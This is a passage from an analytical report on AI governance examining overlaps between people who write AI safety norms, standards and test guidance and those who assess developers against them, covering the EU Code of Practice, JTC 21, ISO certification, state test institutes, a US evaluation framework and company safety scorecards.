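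How much the overlap matters depends on the task. A formal alert needs the support of more than half of the members, and the four drafters hold under 7% of the votes. For a specific piece of advice, however, the Commission may appoint one lead author and two contributors, so a drafter could be one of three people doing the work. The roster confirms that four drafters now advise the enforcer, but it doesn't show which tasks they have been given or whether any of them has judged a company against the Code.

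### What the panel's independence rules cover

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's independence rules, which focus on ties to developers. During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The rules have no look-back period, so a person could leave a developer shortly before joining the panel.

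Members must also declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close family. They must update the declaration when something changes, and the Commission must publish it. This requirement is broader than the question about simultaneous jobs in AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard.

None of these rules mentions having written the Code. A drafter might need to declare it under the general test of how an interest would look to others. The Commission must consider possible conflicts when it assigns tasks, so it could keep Samwald off questions about the chapter he signed, but it does not have to.

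The panel also includes people from organisations that assess developers. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, and Charlotte Stix has worked on governance there. The ban on contracts applies to the individual member and does not expressly cover a contract between a developer and the member's employer, though the duty to declare interests probably does. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which people lost control of models, a subject that such members know unusually well and in which their organisations have a stake.

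Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, which builds tests for the AI Office, and he also belongs to the panel that advises the AI Office on how to test models. If the panel reviewed FAR.AI's tests, he would face a self-review threat even with no developer involved. The Commission could deal with this case by case under the panel's rules, since it appoints the members for each task.

The regulation contains one specific rule about double roles. When the Commission asks a panel member to evaluate a model, it must consider whether the evaluation would affect any panel task the member already has. If it would, the member gives up that task. The rule applies only to current work, not to past drafting.

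Separate rules, in effect since 10 August 2026, govern the independent experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate models. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) criticised the March draft of these rules. Under the draft, the Commission would consider shared ownership, management, staff, resources and contracts with developers over the previous 12 months, but only as factors to weigh, and experts did not have to declare their conflicts of interest.

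Uuk compared the draft with the rules of two EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency considers the past three years of employment in the drug industry, and its rules also cover unpaid advisory roles. The European Food Safety Authority asks for five years of interests, including research funding and investments. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, he recommended three years of public declarations and a 12-month ban on joining a developer after an evaluation. Such a ban would have covered the job talks that METR disclosed in its assessment of Anthropic.

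He would be less strict with people arriving from developers. Until August 2028, they could become evaluators without restrictions based on past ties, because so few others are qualified. After that, a conflicting tie to any developer within the previous year would exclude them. This is a reasonable response to the shortage, since it admits experts while discouraging evaluators from seeking jobs with the companies they assess. But it would also let people evaluate models they had recently helped to build.

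His list of gaps covers research funding, access to computing, advisory boards and institutional dependence, but not writing the norm. The Future of Life Institute also publishes the *AI Safety Index*, so it too was an assessor proposing rules for assessors, although it wanted stricter ones.

### Why a drafter's reading could matter

The Code leaves a lot to interpretation. It calls for "appropriate" measures, "adequate" access and methods that are at least "state-of-the-art". It also requires readers to interpret every commitment in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks. Drafters who assess a company therefore have wide discretion to use their expertise, but also to be lenient or severe.

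The Code became weaker between its second and third drafts, at least on copyright and discrimination, as developers pressed for changes. A chair who later assesses the Code might read a stronger clause they had argued for into the agreed wording, or resist evidence that a compromise they had defended doesn't work.

Neither pattern has appeared in a published decision involving the four drafters. The American cardiologists' rule for panel members with industry ties would be a simple precaution here too. Drafters could explain the history of a clause and let others decide on compliance.

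### Harmonised standards and the committee that writes them

A code of practice is partly a stopgap. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the AI Act as product safety legislation that relies heavily on harmonised standards. These are technical rules that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published a reference to it in the EU's official journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

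A company that meets a harmonised standard starts with a legal presumption that it complies, even if an assessor thinks the standard is too weak. The people who write standards therefore have more power over later judgements than the people who wrote the Code. For general-purpose models, the European Commission said that a suitable harmonised standard should grant the presumption, and that companies could still prove compliance by other adequate means.

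The committee responsible is JTC 21, which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC run jointly. Most of its work on the AI Act concerns "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. National standards bodies send experts to draft the text, and the same bodies vote on the result. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies and about 9% from civil society groups.

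The figures count individuals by employer and group consultancies with industry. They measure only membership, so a member who drafts whole clauses counts the same as one who rarely attends, and they don't reflect the national votes. They are also weak evidence of overlap in the strict sense, because a developer's employee on the committee usually represents a company that others will assess. The consultancies are more relevant, since some of them sell assessments or help clients comply. Measuring overlap would require counting those firms separately and then checking for their names on certificates and audit reports.

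Committee membership is weaker evidence of authorship than involvement in METR's work on responsible scaling policies. A member of a large committee may have lost most of the arguments and may defend little of the final text. The editors and project leaders who steer a particular standard should have the greatest stake in it, so a list of them would be more useful than a list of all 143 members.

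The standards are late. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025, but the first draft made specifically for the Act, on quality management, reached public consultation only that October. In the same month, CEN and CENELEC agreed to let a small group of already active experts finish the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip its final vote if the earlier consultation vote was positive. This should save time, but it leaves the drafting to fewer people and removes one opportunity for others to object.

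The delay has affected the law. Companies had argued that they could not prepare for rules without standards to follow. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the latest for most uses, and August 2028 at the latest for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records that the European Parliament took up the amending law at its first reading in June 2026. A slow committee can therefore influence when assessment begins as well as what assessors look for.

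Standards bodies also have a permanent role in the Advisory Forum, a second group that advises on enforcing the Act, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Their presence is useful because they can explain what a standard means, but the Forum also advises on problems with standardisation, where they would be commenting on their own work.

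### Certification and its impartiality rules

International standards already support a market in AI certification. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and regular checks an organisation uses to control its AI work. A certificate covers this system and does not show that a particular model is safe. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate from the American audit firm Schellman.

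ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to organizations that certify AI management systems. It adds AI-specific requirements, such as what auditors must know, to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems.

Some certifiers belong to organisations that also help to write standards. As Britain's national standards body, BSI organises British participation in the international committee on AI and in JTC 21. Another part of the BSI group sells certification against ISO/IEC 42001. In France, the AFNOR group also combines a national standards body with a certification business. This organisational overlap extends to individuals only if the same employees sit on the committee and audit clients, which cannot be determined from a company name.

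ISO/IEC 17021-1 has stricter safeguards than anything that applies to METR or Transluce:

- A certifier may not offer consulting on management systems, and neither may any other part of the same legal entity.
- Anyone who has advised a client on its management system must stay off that client's audit, normally for at least two years.
- The people who audit a client may not make the final decision to certify it.
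- The certifier must identify threats to its impartiality and consult outside parties about them. Many certifiers use an impartiality committee for this, although the 2015 edition also accepts other methods.

A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, independently checks certifiers against these rules and can withdraw their accreditation. In the EU, accreditation bodies may not sell the services they accredit, so they don't compete with the firms they assess.

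The rules cover self-review as well as financial interests, but ISO/IEC 17021-1's example of self-review is a certifier auditing a management system on which it advised the client. Its definition of consulting covers helping to set up, run or maintain a client's system, but not helping to write the standard used in the audit. The duty to look for threats is open-ended, so a cautious certifier could still list this work as a threat, but the rules do not specifically prohibit it.

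EU law goes further and encourages certifiers to take part in standards work. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the independent bodies that check some high-risk systems may not help to design those systems or advise on them. But Article 31 requires these bodies to take part in European standards organisations, send a representative, or otherwise keep up with the relevant standards. The legislators evidently thought that working on standards would make certifiers more competent, while working for a client would create a conflict of interest.

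That distinction is easier to defend for a standard than for a company's safety framework. A standard has many authors and applies to every company, so a certifier has no obvious reason to pass one client to protect the text. Its interest in the text is more commercial, because certifiers earn money from requirements they can check reliably in a few days. They may therefore favour documented procedures over questions that need lengthy testing. Any such influence would occur in the drafting committee, before the certifier had a client to assess.

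The same concern applies to ISO/IEC 42006, because certifiers who join the committees can help write the rules for their own trade, much as METR and Transluce did with AEF-1. A separate accreditation body checks certifiers against ISO/IEC 42006, whereas evaluators fill in the AEF-1 checklist themselves. An accreditation body can catch a certifier that breaks the standard, but it has no mandate to enforce a requirement that the drafters left out.

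## Government test institutes: who designs the tests and who runs them

State test institutes publish advice on how to evaluate AI and also evaluate models. Certifiers who help write standards have a similar dual role, but they answer to an accreditation body, while the institutes answer to their governments.

The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models and maintains Inspect, a software toolkit that other evaluators use. It also recently released an Engineering Playbook, according to its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The American counterpart is a small centre in the Commerce Department, where Paul Christiano once led AI safety. The centre became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its parent agency, NIST, publishes guidance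 on evaluation. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre agreed in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

When a government institute both writes testing guidance and runs tests, the roles usually don't overlap in the strict sense, because the guidance covers how to measure a model and rarely sets results a developer must achieve. They overlap fully only when a rule makes the result of the institute's own test decisive. Even without such a rule, an institute may be slow to notice that a method it recommended gives wrong answers.

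### Control over design and control over infrastructure

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* is the most detailed study of who does what in government testing. Its seven authors include Robert Trager, the *AI Safety Index* reviewer. They describe any evaluation along four dimensions:

- Power has two parts. Design authority is the say over what to test, how to score it and how to report it. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing, data, funding and model access that the test needs.
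- Access covers the terms on which evaluators get those resources, including how long they last and whether the evaluators run the model themselves or work on somebody else's results.
- Adequacy is how rigorous the evaluation is and how well it suits the places it is meant to inform.
- Independence is the ability to choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and keep going without anyone else's approval or goodwill.

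The researchers also distinguish two levels of design authority. Some participants set the framework, meaning the list of harms, the measures and the scoring rules. Others contribute content, such as tasks or translations, to a framework someone else set. Setting the framework is much closer to writing a norm than contributing content is.

They first applied these ideas to evaluation in Africa. They selected 12 projects from more than 200 candidate sources. The projects ran between November 2022 and December 2025. Three researchers separately coded each project using public documents, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

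| What African participants controlled | Projects | Their independence |
|---|---|---|
| Some or none of the design, and no infrastructure | A multilingual joint test by state institutes; Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents; a Georgia Tech audit of medical AI; a Barcelona study of fetal ultrasound | None in the first, minimal in the second, not assessed in the others |
| The design, but no infrastructure | The language benchmarks Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench; a Kenyan critique of a medical benchmark; a Rwandan-led review of AI in universities | Partial for the benchmarks; the other two ran no models |
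| The design and at least some infrastructure | Lelapa AI and SAfriSenti in South Africa; Sunbird AI in Uganda | Partial for Lelapa AI, high for the other two |

Uhura is an example of the middle position. Masakhane, an African research community, designed the benchmark and translated it into six African languages. It then tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' online services, using free credits from OpenAI. Several co-authors worked for OpenAI. The team could publish what it liked, but it saw only the models' inputs and outputs, and the companies could have ended its access.

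Hardware shortages do not explain every case. The Barcelona study, for example, ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied the scans, and ten African co-authors received credit for collecting images, but the design and analysis took place in Spain.

The study's main finding is that teams with authority over a test's design but not its infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. This follows almost entirely from the definitions. An appendix defines partial independence as controlling design and publication while relying on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw. A high rating also requires control over running the tests, so a team that designed its test but borrowed everything else could not have scored above partial. The researchers acknowledge that the link is "partly built into the definitions", but "partly" seems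 to understate it for this result.

The ratings also depend on how the researchers treated grants. They counted a philanthropic grant as infrastructure the evaluator controls, because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the grant. Sunbird AI, which paid for its computing with a Hewlett Foundation grant, therefore rated high. Someone more worried about donors might have counted grants as outside control, and then SAfriSenti, which had no external funding, would probably have been the only project rated high.

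A document-based study of 12 projects can show that a division of labour exists and describe it precisely, but it can't show how common the division is, since the researchers chose projects with good public records. It also can't show whether a team accepted a limited role willingly, or whether more control would have changed any result.

### Three joint tests by state institutes

The second half of the study covers the international network of state institutes, whose members are mostly from rich countries. The network has published three joint testing exercises, and the researchers made a record for each member's role in each exercise, 29 in total. Seven are blank because the report on the first exercise lists only its leaders. The table groups the institutes by the roles in the other 22.

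| Part in the exercises | Institutes |
|---|---|
| Led all three and ran models each time | Singapore and the United Kingdom |
| Led one, and ran models only in that one | Japan and the United States |
| Never led, but ran models and added something new to the design | Australia (ran models twice), France and South Korea (once each) |
| Ran models once, without adding to the design | The EU AI Office |
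| Wrote new tasks, but has no record of running models | Kenya |
| Translated, annotated and analysed only | Canada |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. Kenya's part grew between the second and third exercises, from marking and analysing answers in Kiswahili to writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them under its own framework. Canada's position was similar to Kenya's, so national income can't be the whole explanation. The two countries may have agreed to specialise.

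Singapore and the UK come closest to the double role, since they set the methods, ran the tests and led the analysis. The report on the third exercise disclosed faults in the scoring, which is some evidence that this overlap did not make them protective of their methods. Automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on which AI model did the scoring. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

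Kenya, which had not chosen the scoring method, provided the human annotation for Kiswahili, so people outside the design team helped expose the method's weakness. Involving outsiders is an easier safeguard than barring designers from running tests, but it works only for faults the outsiders can see. India was not a member, so no Indian institute could check the Hindi and Telugu results.

Trager and his co-authors extend their concern to AEF-1, the evaluators' standard on independence, arguing that organisations which already had the necessary infrastructure did most of the drafting. None of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator documented all of AEF-1's minimum conditions. The researchers note that few academic evaluations anywhere would, so the result reflects the standard as much as the evaluators.

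### Guidance for other evaluators

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*. It draws on the members' own work and builds on draft guidance from NIST. It is intended for third-party evaluators, especially new ones, rather than developers.

The document covers tests that a computer can grade, mainly ones that somebody else has built. An evaluator should first write down why it is testing and exactly which ability it wants to measure. It should then check that a benchmark measures that ability, that the best models don't all get similar top scores, and that the questions have not leaked into training data. Where an AI model does the grading, the evaluator should compare its grades with human judgements on a representative sample, a step the joint exercises had shown to be important.

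The guidance excludes tests of a model's safeguards, of AI agents, and of how a model tends to behave. It also does not cover how to build a test or interpret the results, so it does not specify which score is acceptable. An institute that follows it is therefore not judging whether developers comply with a rule the institute wrote for them.

The document influences which tests people will run by recommending Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, both of which come with many benchmarks installed. The UK and Singapore, which led all three joint exercises, also supply these tools. Recommending software that works is reasonable, but new evaluators with little money will probably choose from the benchmarks it includes. For tests of agents, the document refers readers to a protocol by METR, among other sources, so a private assessor's methods have also become part of official guidance.

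The network recognises part of the problem. It warns that automated grading, which it recommends, encourages evaluators to measure what a machine can easily score instead of what they want to know. METR similarly acknowledged a limitation of its own method in 2023, when it warned that capability tests might miss dangers.

### The unpublished American framework

In the United States, test design has become part of a rule. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of 2 June 2026, directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

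Once a model crosses the threshold and is covered, the government may have up to 30 days with it before the developer gives it to other trusted partners, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. Developers take part voluntarily.

On 4 August officials went over the framework with companies they expected to test. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among those at the meeting. Reports differ on what the companies already knew. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. According to Semafor's *White House silent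 on public release of its AI framework*, those three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. This matters because a company can influence a draft but may only be able to ask questions about a finished text.

The developers are being assessed here, and the risk is that they obtain an easier test. This is a different problem from overlap between writers and assessors. The change from 90 days to 30 is consistent with developer influence, though officials may have had their own reasons for it.

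The framework covers only closed models, which people can use but not download, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. An open model with the same ability to attack networks would escape the review, though testing it before release would arguably be more important, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The framework also does not clearly define the "state-of-the-art" capabilities that a covered model must have.

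Outsiders can't tell what else is missing, because the White House decided to give the details only to participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) broke this news on the day of the meeting. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The day before, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, had asked the president to release it. They argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and enable regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the body meant to oversee it. Nolan's *Washington is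 keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported in August that smaller developers had already complained about the head start.

The government has a reasonable case for working with developers. Officials want to understand a model's security implications before it reaches the market, when only the developer has it. The executive order rules out compulsory licensing, so early access depends on cooperation. This fits the administration's general approach. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the White House announced its voluntary accord with developers in September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

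Cooperation has not always meant leniency. In June the government effectively took two Anthropic models off the market through export controls, then worked with the company to improve security before the models returned. Governments routinely consult the companies that a rule will affect. Developers had better access than others during the drafting of the European Code, but anyone could read the drafts.

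Secrecy is easier to justify for the test questions than for everything else, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. According to Constantin's report, the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not. In 2026, Canada's AI safety institute advised evaluators to state a test's purpose and methods clearly while withholding dangerous details. The coalition asked for much the same, accepting that officials might have good reasons to withhold some portions.

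### Who the American testers report to

Political control is a separate threat to independence. A superior may alter or suppress an assessor's sound finding, or cancel the next test. Replacing the assessor with someone who had no part in writing the norm would not prevent this.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre.

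The Associated Press followed on 8 November with a story that ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House arrangement was informal and that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to adopt it. Critics feared that the White House would politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, or that the centre's findings would be softened to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI.

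Neither report identifies a case of the White House changing a finding. But CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems by August, when members of Congress began asking why. Political pressure is one possible explanation, and the centre's own weakness is another. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lasted only days in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since.

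The new arrangement may also create some overlap of authorship among senior officials. The June order required the agencies drafting the test framework to consult Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Kratsios, the president's science adviser. If CAISSI helps run tests under the framework, these two officials will have been consulted on the rules and will also supervise some of the testers. Moving those testers back under the Commerce Department would end this overlap, but they would still be open to political influence because the commerce secretary also serves the president.

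Three bills in Congress would give the Commerce Department a much larger role. They would create a new regulator there to set up an evaluation system for advanced AI and give the government power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The regulator could end up both writing the tests and acting on the results.

Car safety offers a precedent for combining the roles. The Associated Press story points out that the US road safety agency both crash-tests cars and writes national safety standards. The agency shares its crash data with the public, so carmakers and independent engineers can dispute its conclusions. Outsiders have no comparable way to check CAISI's recent work.

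## Company scorecards: what the raters' criteria include and omit

Outsiders can check company scorecards more easily than the American government's tests, because raters publish their criteria along with the grades. Readers can see which subjects the criteria omit, so scorecards are unusually good evidence on blind spots. Two of the best-known scorecards come from organisations that also help write AI norms.

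### How SaferAI scores a safety framework

SaferAI, a French risk-management non-profit, released ratings on 65 criteria in July 2025 (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025). The full study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), followed in December and scored the published frameworks of 12 developers. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with security and safeguards, and governing the company's decisions.

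Each criterion has a checklist. A framework gets 0% if it does not mention the subject, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 75%, 90% or 100% for increasingly thorough ones. Saying that the company "may" do something earns less than saying that it "will".

One criterion is whether the company states, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. Meta scored 75% because it listed the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. They published the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company or a critic can dispute any of them.

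Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. This composite scored 54% overall, 75% on governance and 39% on risk analysis. The median governance score was 20%, so companies could improve their governance a lot by copying one another, but good methods of risk analysis may not exist yet.

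The scores are based on documents, so a company could earn marks for setting a danger threshold too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring auditors who lack independence. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not detect either problem.

### SaferAI's part in the norms behind its criteria

SaferAI took the criteria from its own proposal for how developers should manage risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Three of the proposal's six authors, Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, also co-wrote the December study, which makes this overlap in the strict sense.

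SaferAI has also worked on one of the documents it scored. The December study discloses in its footnotes that SaferAI "contributed to the process of writing" the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. SaferAI's founder, Campos (2025), goes further in the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, saying that SaferAI "co-wrote" the framework. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind.

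SaferAI's staff take part in official standards work too:

- James Gealy, its standardisation lead, is co-leader of the European standard on AI risk management in JTC 21, and edits an international specification on testing advanced language models, according to AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*.
- Campos's OECD profile, *Siméon Campos*, describes him as a technical expert at the international and European standards bodies.
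- SaferAI representatives attended JTC 21's November 2025 plenary within their national delegations, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) records.
- A project description on the funding site Manifund lists involvement in the EU's Code of Practice, an American government consortium on AI safety, and a taskforce on the G7's reporting scheme for AI developers.

G42's score is the obvious one to check for leniency, because SaferAI helped write the company's framework. G42 ranks third because of its 38% score in governance, and on the average of the other three groups it would rank fifth. It was the only company with a high mark for a management risk committee (90%, against 25% for the next best), and it had the top mark for external audits. A framework written with SaferAI's help would naturally include the committees and audits that SaferAI recommends, so it could score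 well even if marked fairly. SaferAI's published reasoning also includes criticism of G42, for instance for leaving its highest danger level without detailed safeguards.

G42's marks also feed into the composite of best practices. The composite's 54% score is meant to show what the industry has already achieved, but some of the top marks in it belong to a framework that SaferAI helped write. It would be fairer for people with no tie to SaferAI to rescore the frameworks with the company names removed.

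The median score partly measures how far companies are from SaferAI's own proposal, so SaferAI has more opportunity to be harsh than lenient. Campos and colleagues want developers to state how much risk they will accept, preferably as probability multiplied by severity. American aviation rules, for example, allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. No AI company states its limit in this form, and every company scored below 25% on this part of the assessment. A rater who doubted that anyone could estimate such probabilities for AI would give these criteria less weight, and the scores would rise. SaferAI calls its benchmark aspirational and says that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

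Campos gives an example of a change that a specialist can catch but that a reviewer who saw only the new text would have no reason to question. Anthropic removed insider threats from one of its security standards ten days before it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it had changed its view of the risk, but Campos suspects that the company was also not ready to meet the old standard.

### The AI Safety Index

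The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

| Domain | Indicators | Main subjects | Best grade | Companies with an F |
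|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Internal and external tests for dangerous capabilities | C+ | 4 |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | B- | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | The same four groups that SaferAI uses | B- | 2 |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling very advanced AI | D+ | 6 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure and protection for whistleblowers | B | 4 |
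| Information sharing | 10 | Transparency, voluntary commitments, lobbying | B+ | 0 |

The institute's staff gathered evidence until 3 June, mostly from public documents. They also sent each company 35 questions, and five companies answered. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies, though not every reviewer graded every domain. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. Existential safety, with four indicators, therefore counts as much toward the overall grade as current harm, with nine.

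The institute chose reviewers for expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest", but at least three of them have helped shape AI norms. Robert Trager co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. Yi Zeng belongs to the expert group that drafted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. None of them was formally judging compliance with those documents. The institute showed reviewers the relevant parts of SB 53 as background but told them to use their own judgement.

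Stuart Russell has been an adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, and David Krueger was a founding research director at the UK AI Security Institute. These roles don't show that either of them wrote a norm. The biographies of Sharon Li and Tegan Maharaj mention no official work on AI safety.

The Index's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a clearer case of overlap than the reviewers. The institute says it is best known for the Asilomar principles, an early set of norms for AI. In October 2025 it organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. The Index gives companies credit for endorsing that statement and for answering the institute's own survey. These two indicators should have little effect on grades, because with equal weights they would make up a thirtieth of the overall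 grade.

The Index and SaferAI's ratings are also not fully independent. For the domain on safety frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but its own reviewers set the grades. Anthropic and OpenAI lead on both scorecards, but this agreement is weak confirmation because both sets of raters started from the same indicators. If those indicators leave something out, the Index may too.

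### What low grades can and cannot rule out

The low grades are evidence against the raters simply being lenient. A rater who wanted to please developers would not give the highest-scoring one 34%, or fail three companies out of nine. Neither organisation needs a developer's permission to publish, so both have less reason to hold back than an assessor who works inside a company.

But how high a grade is depends heavily on the benchmark, because raters can read the same kind of evidence and mean different things by a good mark. Anthropic's framework got 34% from SaferAI and a B- from the Index's reviewers, who used SaferAI's indicators. The reviewers graded a later version, but the policy is unlikely to have improved that much, since they criticised Anthropic for weakening it.

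A low grade also reveals nothing about subjects outside the criteria. Any score of this kind is a weighted average:

score = (weight₁ × mark₁) + (weight₂ × mark₂) + …

A subject left out of the criteria has no effect on a company's score. Suppose two companies have identical safety frameworks, but only one protects its users from discrimination. If the criteria omit discrimination, both companies get the same score, however strict the rater is.

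### Asking what a document permits

Another method examines the powers a document gives people. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) applied it to OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework. They first compared the framework with a catalogue of 24 categories of AI risk from the academic literature. They then classified each clause about three decision-makers (the chief executive or a delegate, an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee) as a request, demand, encouragement, refusal or mere permission.

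OpenAI's framework requests some evaluation in three of the 24 categories, covering biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It requests research in three more. In the other 18, including discrimination, privacy and the quality of employment, OpenAI can choose whether to evaluate the risk. According to Coggins and colleagues, the framework does not require evaluation in any category.

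One provision shows how the two methods differ. The framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for reviewing evidence about dangerous models and recommending safeguards, but it also lets leadership decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for having an advisory committee, the highest score of any company. It gave OpenAI 50% on a separate criterion, whether anyone can challenge management, and cited the filibuster clause. Coggins and colleagues read the same clause as allowing the chief executive to bypass risk evaluations. On this reading, the committee has influence only when the chief executive allows it.

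SaferAI noticed the weakness, but its verdict differs from that of Coggins and colleagues because it adds up marks. A company can score 90% for having a committee and 50% for the committee's power, even though a committee is of little use without power. The *AI Safety Index* reviewers reached a verdict closer to that of Coggins and colleagues, and the Index recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the committee.

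Coggins and colleagues probably go too far in the other direction. They define a "demand" as something nobody can work around, and point out that the framework is only a PDF. No voluntary company policy could pass that test, so it can't separate a strong policy from a weak one. OpenAI's board committee can also reverse a decision, a power for which SaferAI gave another 90%. Coggins and colleagues discount this partly because they say the chief executive co-leads the committee, but Sam Altman had left it in September 2024. OpenAI also calls the framework one part of its approach to safety, so a risk missing from it may appear in another policy.

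These researchers also relied on their own tools. Jenny Davis, a co-author, developed the method of classifying clauses, and Alexander Saeri helped build the catalogue of risks. The researchers had no known role in writing company frameworks, but they still had an intellectual stake in these tools, and raters without such a stake may be hard to find.

### Subjects the criteria leave out

The three assessments leave out different things.

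| Subject | SaferAI's ratings | *AI Safety Index* | Coggins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present harm to users | Outside the main focus, except harmful manipulation | Included, through benchmarks, privacy and reported incidents | Included as a gap in OpenAI's framework |
| Bias and discrimination | Not one of the four suggested risk areas | Only through general safety benchmarks | Included as a gap |
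| Jobs and working conditions | Not one of the four suggested risk areas | No indicator | Included as a gap |
| Environmental damage | Not one of the four suggested risk areas | No indicator, but the institute acknowledges this | Included as a gap |
| Whether companies follow their policies | Not scored | Partly, through incidents and treatment of whistleblowers | Not examined |
| Whether assessors helped write the policy | No sign of it in the published results | Not among the ties the survey asks about | Not examined |

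SaferAI's four suggested areas are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Under its criteria, companies also earn credit for explaining why they left a risk out and for looking for risks nobody has listed, which partly addresses blind spots. Nine of the 12 companies scored 0% on searching for unknown risks, and none scored above 10%. But a company could explain its exclusions well, get a good mark, and still do nothing about discrimination.

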